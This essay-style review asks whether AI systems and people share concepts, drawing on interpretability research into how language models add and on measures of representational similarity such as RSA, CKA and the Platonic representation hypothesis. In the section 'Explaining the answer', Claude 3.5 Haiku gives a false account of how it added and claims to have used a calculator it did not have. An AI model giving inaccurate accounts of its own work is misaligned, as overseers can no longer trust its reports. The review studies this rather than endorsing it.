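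*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. Another finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Like many people, the model uses a memorized table of one-digit sums to find the last digit, but it does not carry.

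In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to odd numbers or to numbers of a certain size. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they raise it enough for the model to produce that answer. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

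The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a simple rule, but it also responds to a position on the circle of 2. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found both patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. In the layer where the model combines the two numbers, switching off 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others left it at 86%. Each of the 28 neurons looks like a separate rule, so describing them one by one gives a bag of heuristics. But the neurons form groups, one for each circle, and describing the groups gives an algorithm in which each group computes where the answer belongs on its circle.

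Llama uses the same neurons for dates and times. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying activity between tasks. Activity from the sum 6 + 8 made the model answer "February" to questions about other months, and activity from the August question made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. Transfers from months to sums worked in over 60% of cases, counting those in which the model gave the right number plus 100.

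Months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7, yet Llama adds them with circles of 2, 5 and 10. Llama has no fingers to count on, but it has learned to count in tens from what people write. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. It also showed that a network can learn such a cycle without being able to use it. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger cycle of 10 than a *transformer* (the type behind most language models) trained on the same text, but a simple classifier could read a number's last digit only from the transformer's representations. Finding a similar pattern in two systems is therefore weak evidence that they use it in the same way.

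### Mistakes with long numbers

Systems that give the same answer to 36 + 59 can give different answers to longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from 2025 or earlier add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits when asked for only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model that could not run a program. Some errors came from shifting one number sideways relative to the other, and some from carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

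People make both mistakes on paper, but not always in the same circumstances as GPT-5. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it receives long numbers in blocks of three digits. We wouldn't expect a person to find adding 60-digit numbers easier than adding 59-digit ones.

The carrying mistakes also have an unfamiliar cause. A person adding with a pencil starts at the right, so she knows what to carry before she reaches the next column. A language model writes its answer from left to right and has to choose the first digit before writing the rest. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. They found that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then, in effect, rounds it down to a whole number. In a smaller sum such as 247 + 352, 47 and 52 add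 up to 99, which is 0.99 of the hundred needed for a carry. The correct carry is 0, but a small disturbance can push 0.99 past 1, and the model then writes 6 instead of 5 as the first digit. In 241 + 321 the quantity is only 0.62, so the same disturbance is too small to cause a mistaken carry.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute such errors to models using a simpler rule that looks only one digit ahead. The rule works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for several. Unusual sums can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary ones. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry must pass through one column after another.

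Networks also differ from one another in their mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on multiplication. When one Qwen model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this tendency. If these differences in processing were enough to make concepts different, the Qwen and Llama models would have different concepts of multiplication, whatever we concluded about people.

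### Applying the standards to addition

A network that gets short sums right and long ones wrong might be following a rule other than addition that gives the same answers for short numbers. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about people in 1982. Each of us has added only a limited set of numbers, and our answers fit many rules besides addition. In practice, when a person gets a 50-digit sum wrong, we don't conclude that she means something else by "plus", because she would accept correction.

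Similar evidence suggests that the models refer to addition. Bie and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run programs, it usually wrote a short one to calculate the sum, and few errors remained. When Qwen wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could often recover the correct one from its internal activity. This suggests that the model made a mistake in addition rather than correctly following a different rule.

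The case for a shared inferential role is also fairly strong. Anthropic's researchers found that the representation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also becomes active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960, which meant adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers substituted the representation for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it works out (4 + 5) × 3. This flexibility resembles the recombination that Shea treats as central to concepts, though it does not show that a model can combine addition with every other concept it has.

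Llama 3.1 8B could answer most arithmetic questions about months but could not do the same arithmetic when Feucht and colleagues posed it as explicit modular addition. On many of the month questions it got wrong, it had found the correct sum but failed to convert it into a month. A person who has never heard of modular addition might also fail the explicit version and still know what adding is.

Requiring the same algorithm is a stricter standard, but people don't always use the same one either. Someone who thinks concepts differ when the processing behind them differs could reply that all the methods a person can use matter, since a person who adds 36 and 59 by rounding could have carried the 1 instead. But a language model that answers immediately can also write the sum out column by column, with each written digit available for the next step, as on paper.

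The clearest difference is in format, since nothing people report about arithmetic suggests that they represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Researchers at Goodfire suspect that no person would work out which month comes six months after August the way Llama does. A person might recite the months or picture them in a ring. But these are also different formats, and two people who use them can still agree that the answer is February.

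### Explaining the answer

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Anthropic's researchers asked it how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the computation again and found the same two pathways as before. In their view, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process of adjustment that gave it no knowledge of its own method. The model's accounts are sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation. But when it was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have.

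People are similarly limited in reporting how they add. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on a distinction by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon between reports of what a person attended to during a task and explanations that require further inference. Someone who carries a 1 on paper attends to it and can report it accurately. Someone who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 has much less to report. If pressed, she may say that taking 1 from the 6 turns the sum into 5 + 10, which is a good reason to believe the answer whether or not she got it that way.

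Haiku's reply misdescribes how the model added 36 and 59, but it also gives a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. Being able to justify an answer is part of the inferential role of addition, so the reply is modest evidence that the model shares the concept, though not that it adds as people do. The mismatch between the reply and the model's processing would count against sharing the concept only if having a concept required knowing how one processes it. By that standard people would lack many of their own concepts, since nobody can describe what their neurons do when they remember a sum.

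There may still be a difference of degree, since a person who says she carried the 1 usually did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the model's internal state, not just on reading its own output. Haiku's account of its sum is inaccurate, so it doesn't qualify. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make such accounts more faithful. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) says studies of this kind have concluded that models can learn to explain their own workings better than other models can, but it attributes this to architecture rather than introspection. Even if a model learned to describe its two pathways correctly, it would still use them to add.

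## How can concepts be compared between systems that are built differently?

Researchers could compare ways of adding because they had traced many of the steps. Nobody has traced in comparable detail how a brain or a language model uses a concept like *dog*, but researchers can record the activity that a picture of a dog produces in each system. Comparing the recordings is difficult because one system's units do not correspond to another's. If a network with two units represents a car as (4, 3) and a network with three units represents it as (0, 6, 8), we can't measure the distance between the two points because they are in different spaces.

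Researchers usually compare such systems by their *representational geometry*, the pattern of distances among a system's internal responses to a set of items. This approach draws partly on a philosophical dispute about whether thinkers with different brains can have similar concepts.

### Concepts as places in a space

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a neural network's activity forms a space in which nearby points have similar meanings. Each neuron is one dimension, and its activity level is the position along it. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in such spaces. The theory could explain why people recognize "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor", since the two words would produce activity at nearby points.

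Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that the theory gives no way to compare two people's concepts. Closeness can make two concepts similar only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) illustrates this with a space for faces. If one dimension is the width of the nose, faces that look alike may end up close together. If that dimension is replaced with the weight of the face's owner, closeness no longer predicts which faces look alike. Similarity of concepts therefore seems to presuppose that the dimensions mean the same thing for both people, and sameness of meaning was the original problem.

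Differences in people's beliefs add to the problem. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to say how many such differences two concepts of Nebraska can have and still be similar.

### Comparing distances

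Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that we can compare networks without matching their dimensions, by measuring the distances between points within each network and checking whether the two sets of distances agree. Earlier researchers had drawn tree diagrams of which items a network grouped together. The diagram for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, put *k* next to the hard *c* and separated vowels from consonants. A correlation between distances gives a number for how similar two networks are, which a pair of tree diagrams doesn't.

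Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks the samples in different forms, and compared these forms to the sense organs of different species. Three of the forms were based on measurements of each sample at 12 wavelengths of light. One gave the measurements as decimals, another gave them as 96 zeros and ones, and the third spread each measurement over five input units. The fourth form gave only the three digits of the sample's number in the list. Because the list was in order of colour, a network could still learn to name the colours from these numbers.

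Each network had a hidden layer of three units between input and output. Laakso and Cottrell calculated the distance between every pair of samples in that layer, giving 196,251 distances per network, and correlated the distances in one network with those in another. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of distances rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Networks that received the samples in the same form but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Networks that received the measurements in different forms had correlations above 0.8. Correlations between networks that received measurements and networks that received list numbers were somewhat lower.

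Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the decimal inputs and the spread-out inputs had a correlation of almost 1 before any network processed them. A network also has to separate the five colours in its hidden layer to name them, and most pairs of samples consist of two different colours.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among networks with three or more units that received light measurements, the average correlation was 0.934. The correlation between their hidden layers and the inputs was only 0.23, so the hidden layers were not just copies of the inputs. The average was also 0.934 among networks that received list numbers. But the correlation between the two groups was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell think was probably because they trained the networks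 for less time than before.

These experiments are good evidence that the number of units makes little difference to the geometry, but weaker evidence about the effect of different senses. Three of the four "species" received the same measurements in different notation. Only the networks given list numbers received a different kind of information, and agreement was lowest where the inputs differed most.

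### Similar activity or similar meaning?

In 1998 Churchland called this work "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, because it could compare networks with different connections, inputs and numbers of neurons. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had changed the subject. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while the dimensions of a space of meanings are properties such as the width of a nose. In their view, Churchland had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but had given no reason to think that similar brain states have similar meanings. They imagined a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. In a larger brain, where the same neurons had other connections, the same activity might do something else, or nothing.

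Laakso and Cottrell take the link between distance and meaning from Churchland's theory. They argue that *if* distances capture meaning, we can compare meanings across networks. This rebuts the objection that the theory makes comparison impossible, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings could replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. A person who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, however similar it is, so an explanation of what she buys has to identify exactly what she wants.

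These examples count against a theory on which concepts refer only approximately, but not against the middle reading of publicity, which requires the same reference and only similar cognitive content. Anyone who adopts that reading, however, needs something other than distances to determine what a concept refers to. Fodor and Lepore make a related point about the dimensions. If causal links to red things explain why a dimension represents redness, then causal links to dogs could explain why a thinker's concept represents dogs, without appeal to the concept's position in a space. On that view, representational geometry can be used to compare people's conceptions, but it leaves open whether they share a concept.

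People also have different histories, so each has learned things about dogs that others haven't. Fodor and Lepore call the resulting difficulty the problem of *collateral information*. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland's supporters can't use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to solve it. The simulations included little of this kind of difference, because every network learned the same five names for samples from the same list. Nothing in them corresponded to one person having heard of Guadalajara when another had not.

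Comparing distances can reveal some unusual beliefs. Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. She would probably respond to rocks and animals more similarly than other people do, which would lower the correlation between her distances and theirs. But this would happen only if the researcher included animals in the comparison. If the items were just rocks, bricks and feathers, her unusual belief might not show. Choosing the items therefore raises much the same problem as choosing the dimensions.

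### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had a practical version of the same problem. To test a computer model against brain recordings, they had to decide which unit of the model corresponded to which neuron, or to which small cube of tissue in a brain scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced a method that avoids this decision. It has four steps:

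1. Choose a set of items and present them to both systems.
2. Record the pattern of activity that each item produces in each system.
3. Within each system, calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. The resulting table is called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*.
4. Calculate the correlation between the corresponding distances in the two matrices.

Suppose system A has two units and system B has three. A represents a dog as (0, 0), a wolf as (1, 0), a car as (4, 3) and a truck as (5, 3). B represents them as (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2), (0, 6, 8) and (0, 6, 10). Four items make six pairs:

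| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 10 |
| Dog and truck | 5.83 | 11.66 |
| Wolf and car | 4.24 | 8.49 |
| Wolf and truck | 5 | 10 |
| Car and truck | 1 | 2 |

Every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation is 1, even though no unit in B has the same activations as a unit in A. We could still match some units here, because B's third unit is always twice as active as A's first. But if we rotated all of B's points together, each unit would become a mixture of the old ones and we would lose that match, while the distances would stay the same.

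The score depends partly on how researchers measure and compare distances. They can measure the distance between two patterns as a straight line or as one minus their correlation, and they can compare the sizes of the distances or only their order. According to *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), a large comparison of distance measures on brain data found that none was best in every study.

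Brain recordings also contain noise, which tends to make patterns look further apart than they are. Researchers can correct for this if they have recorded each item more than once. They multiply the difference between two patterns in one set of recordings by the same difference in an independent set, so that random errors cancel out on average. Newer statistical methods estimate whether a result would hold for both other items and other people.

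Even without noise, a high score can hide an important mismatch. A system could respond to dogs as A responds to wolves, and to wolves as A responds to dogs. Its distances would still have a correlation of 0.94 with A's, because both systems place the two animals close together and far from the vehicles. That would look impressive in a published study, but anyone who used the system to tell pets from predators would mistake dogs for wolves and wolves for dogs.

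### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use a related measure, *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019. To calculate it, write each system's activations as a table with a row for each item and a column for each unit. Subtract the average of each column from every number in it, and call the resulting tables *X* and *Y*. Then:

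CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The table *Y*ᵀ*X* has one entry for each pairing of a unit in *Y* with a unit in *X*. To get each entry, we multiply the two units' numbers for each item and add up the results. The entry is far from zero if the two units tend to rise and fall together, or if one tends to rise as the other falls. The vertical bars mean that we square every entry in a table, add up the squares and take the square root. The top of the formula therefore combines all pairings of units, so nobody has to decide which units correspond. The bottom adjusts for how much the activity varies within each system, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

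For system A, the entries of *X*ᵀ*X* are 17, 12, 12 and 9. Their squares add up to 658, whose square root is about 25.65. The corresponding figure for B is four times as large, about 102.6, and multiplying the two gives 2,632. The numerator is also 2,632, so the CKA of A and B is 1.

CKA shares the main strengths and weaknesses of comparing distances. It doesn't change if we rotate all the points or multiply every activation by the same number. But it gives most weight to the biggest differences in activity, which here are between animals and vehicles, so the system that swaps dogs and wolves still has a CKA of 0.95 with A.

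### Different systems with the same geometry

Two systems can also have the same geometry because they respond to different features that happen to occur together. Suppose a set of photographs always shows dogs on a lawn, wolves in undergrowth, cars on asphalt and trucks on concrete. A system that responds only to background texture might represent the four kinds of photograph as (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3) and (5, 3), since a lawn looks more like undergrowth than like asphalt. Its distances would match A's exactly, and both measures would give a score of 1.

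We could tell the two systems apart with new photographs. If we photograph the dog on asphalt and the car on a lawn, A's responses stay the same, but the texture system now represents the dog as (4, 3) and the car as (0, 0). The correlation between the two sets of distances falls from 1 to −0.49, and CKA falls to 0.002.

Dujmović and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen with realistic networks and with brain data. They trained a network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as ships and cats. They trained other networks on copies of the photographs, each with a single pixel changed, whose position indicated the category. These networks learned to rely entirely on that pixel, so they sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals.

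In one version, the researchers placed the pixels for two categories close together whenever the ordinary network represented those categories as similar. When they compared the two networks' distances for the altered photographs, the score was about as high as for two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances. Dujmović and colleagues call such a match between systems that use different features the *mimic effect*, and the dependence of the score on the choice of test images the *modulation effect*.

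They got similar results with brains. One experiment used recordings from an area of the monkey brain important for recognizing objects, made while the monkeys looked at 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a white five-by-five-pixel patch to each image and trained networks to rely on it. When they positioned the patches to suit the monkeys' responses, these networks matched the monkey brain as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

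In the last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixels' positions without using brain responses, to test whether a misleading feature could still line up with those responses when no one had arranged it to. They put the pixels for animals and people in one part of the image and those for inanimate objects in another, with the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network trained on these pixels matched scans of the human brain as well as an ordinary network did. Real features may be arranged in much the same way, since photographs of cats and dogs are probably more alike in colour and texture, as well as in shape, than photographs of cats and ships.

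These experiments don't show that misleading features explain the matches that other researchers have found between networks and brains. Dujmović and colleagues say that settling this question would require identifying those features, which is difficult because photographs contain so many. They recommend testing systems on more varied images and running controlled experiments that change one feature at a time. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) also call for more studies that manipulate images in ways motivated by theory.

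A defender of Churchland's theory could accept all this and still say that systems with the same geometry represent the same things, whatever features they use. But then a network that can't recognize a cat without a telltale pixel would represent cats in the same way as a person, and would stop doing so as soon as someone removed the pixel. It makes more sense to say that the network's activity represents the position of the pixel. If so, representational geometry does not determine reference.

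### Changing the internal state

Swapping backgrounds tests what *produces* a system's internal state. For a functionalist, a concept also depends on what the state leads to, and a table of distances contains no information about that. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) similarly conclude in *Meaning from matching* that representational similarity analysis can't fully describe a mechanism that represents something by itself. In their theory, a structural match, for instance between patterns in a brain and categories in the world, carries information, but a mechanism represents something only if it uses such information to refer to a thing, identify its characteristics and check whether the information is right.

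In an artificial network, researchers can test how a state is used by changing it while keeping the input the same. Suppose system A can answer questions, and we show it a dog but change its internal state from (0, 0) to (4, 3), its usual state for a car. If A's answers depend on this state, it should now answer that the thing has wheels and doesn't need feeding. If it still answers as if the thing were a dog, its answers must depend on something else, even though we measured the distances between its states correctly.

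Feucht and colleagues used interventions of this kind to study addition. They switched neurons off, and they copied activity from one question to another. Copying is usually the more informative test because it succeeds only if the network gives the particular answer the researchers predicted, whereas damage to many different parts of a network can make it less accurate.

Researchers can also copy a state from one system to another if they first work out how to translate it. In the worked example, we can turn any state of A into a state of B by doubling both numbers, swapping them and putting a zero in front. If A represents a van as (4.5, 3), the translation is (0, 6, 9). We could put B into that state and ask it about the object. If B gave sensible answers about a van, that would be evidence that the two states have similar roles in the two systems, which we can't learn from a correlation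 alone. But the translation has to be simple, because a complicated enough one could supply knowledge about vans that B lacks.

Interventions can also mislead. They may put the system in a state it never enters by itself, and a strange answer is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Switching off a group of neurons may have no effect if others can do the same job. If the texture system had learned to name things by their backgrounds, copying states would not reveal this, because the state (4, 3) would make it answer "car", just as it does in A. Only changing the background would reveal the difference, so a convincing comparison has to change both the inputs and the internal states.

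Researchers can copy the activity for a concept from one artificial network into another, but they can't yet do this between a network and a person. Nobody can copy the activity for *wolf* even from one person's brain into another's. Magnetic pulses disturb a whole patch of the brain at once, and the disturbance can spread. Comparisons between people and AI systems therefore rely mainly on behaviour and representational geometry. The best available check on these comparisons is to change what both the person and the system are shown.

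## Do differently built neural networks end up with the same representations?

The general argument assumes that systems with different architectures have different processing profiles. Researchers can test part of this assumption on neural networks, because they can vary a network's architecture, training data or learning method and check whether its representations change. If the assumption is right, differently built networks should represent things differently, but some researchers think their representations are becoming more alike.

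### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks improve, they converge on one way of representing the world, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from pictures or from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. A photograph of a lighthouse and the caption "a lighthouse at dusk" are like two shadows of the same lighthouse. On this hypothesis, a network that learns from enough pictures or enough text comes to represent the world that produced them.

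To test this, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that produced the most similar activity in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten other captions that produced the most similar activity in the language model. They then counted the *mutual nearest neighbours*, which are the pictures on the first list whose captions are on the second. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have three mutual nearest neighbours, that pair scores 0.3. The overall score is the average for all the pairs, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

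Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, training methods and data, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more than weak models did. But the scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

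They also cite *model stitching* experiments, in which researchers connect part of one network to part of another through a simple added layer. Merullo and colleagues (2022) found that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the combined system to describe pictures and answer questions about them well. This is stronger evidence than matching neighbours, because the language model has to use the vision model's states.

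Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for ten. Another is capacity, since a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to form something close to the best representation, if there is one. The last is a preference for simple solutions. A large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger as networks grow.

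They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealized world. Some networks learn by judging which things occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to two things depends, apart from a constant, on their *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Suppose that 10% of scenes contain snow, 5% contain skis and 4% contain both. If snow and skis were unrelated, only 0.5% of scenes would contain both, so they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI is log 8, or about 2.08. If everything in this world had exactly one picture and one word, snow and skis would occur together as often in pictures as in text. A network that learned from pictures and one that learned from text would therefore arrive at the same similarity between snow and skis.

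Real pictures and words do not match one to one. As Huh and colleagues admit, a caption can't fully convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. They expect two models to agree only as far as their data contain the same information. They also note that developers often want AI systems to resemble people and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Some of the convergence may therefore come from developers' choices rather than from the world.

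### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

The idea that many tasks leave few workable representations comes from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, who call it the *contravariance principle* in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. They count one task as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. For example, a network could tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background in many ways, perhaps just by checking for a corner. Few of those methods would help it sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 kinds of object.

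Given that definition, a harder task can't have more solutions than an easier one, and Cao and Yamins accept that the principle is a tautology. But it takes evidence to show that a particular task is hard enough to force similar solutions. They think object recognition probably is hard enough, partly because engineers tried many methods that failed before they found one that worked.

The principle gives us no reason to expect similar systems if the task is easy. It may also fail if the systems work under different constraints, and brains and computers differ in their materials, speed and use of energy. A species may also keep an unusual solution because its ancestors had it, even though others would work as well. And the few solutions to a hard task can still be very different. Seeing is hard, yet evolution produced both camera eyes and compound eyes.

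Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems about pairs of networks that solve the same task. They measure difficulty by how many units a layer needs for the task. If neither network has redundant units, and a linear map converts the final layer of one into the final layer of the other, then except in vanishingly rare cases their earlier layers match unit by unit, apart from the order and scale of the units.

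Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarities between brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable for hard tasks. Their conclusion depends on brains and large networks having so little redundancy and on training avoiding the rare exceptions, but they establish neither. The theorems do not cover models that learn different tasks, such as a vision model and a language model, and the two researchers expect much less similarity between those.

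Their work shows that comparing distances can understate similarity as well as overstate it. If one network has a hundred copies of a unit and the other has only one, the distances between items may differ greatly even though the two networks compute the same things.

### Translation without examples

Researchers can test whether networks share structure by trying to translate between their representations. Many search systems use a model that turns each passage of text into a vector, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. Two models usually produce unrelated vectors for the same passage, but researchers could learn to translate between them using enough passages embedded by both.

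Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between two models' embeddings without using any passage embedded by both. They took a million embeddings from one model and a million of different passages from another. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator to meet three main conditions. Another network should be unable to distinguish the translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and passages should stay about as similar to one another as before. This can work for the same reason that someone could match two unlabelled maps of French towns. The distances between the towns are irregular enough that only one way of laying one map over the other fits well.

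Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For pairs drawn from five text models, the closest candidate was right between 82% and 100% of the time. Three of the models were based on the same earlier network and needed hardly any translation, but vec2vec also worked for the others, for which the untranslated vectors never matched the right candidate. The translations also kept some of the meaning. For some pairs of models, a program that turns embeddings back into text recovered information about up to 80% of a set of emails.

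The results were less consistent for unfamiliar material. Accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Their experiments are good evidence that text models with different designs and training data can share a detailed structure. But all the models were transformers, so they were much more like one another than like a brain.

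In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how vision and language models align at the level of shared categories, such as dogs. Later work suggests that the two kinds of model agree best at this level.

### How much do vision and language models agree?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike just because they are larger. If each network has thousands of units and the test has only about a thousand items, some measures of similarity give high scores even to unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have more layers.

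To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reached. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With linear CKA as the measure of similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

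Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global agreement changed both how much of the space a measure covers and whether it depends on exact distances. Gröger and colleagues tried a measure of short distances and found no agreement after the correction. Their result may therefore depend more on whether a measure uses neighbours or distances than on whether it is local or global.

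Even the agreement about neighbours is less detailed than it sounds. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a red sports car may include a bus, because there is nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours may be other cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be captions about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not rule out agreement.

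The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that both the original study and the one by Gröger and colleagues had measured agreement about broad categories. Models trained on overlapping parts of the internet could be expected to agree about those. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the tests for agreement in a single order. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree by the test at the top, but the evidence for it comes from a test near the bottom.

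Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer captions would close the gap by giving language models more of the information in the pictures. Using photographs in 1,000 categories, they found that agreement improved with longer captions but stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. When they compared the average position of each category, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, not far below the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared individual photographs, vision and language models agreed only 51% to 58% as well as vision models agreed with one another.

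The trend towards greater agreement may also be ending. Newer language models do better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but in the original 1,024-item test they do not match vision models as closely as the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continues on tests closer to plain text prediction. Koepke and colleagues compare language and vision models to species with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as an animal perceives it. A tick's *Umwelt* consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's largely of echoes.

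### The same picture from different networks

In all these comparisons, the networks also differ in what they can do. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by comparing networks with the same output. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture that shows everything the network can do.

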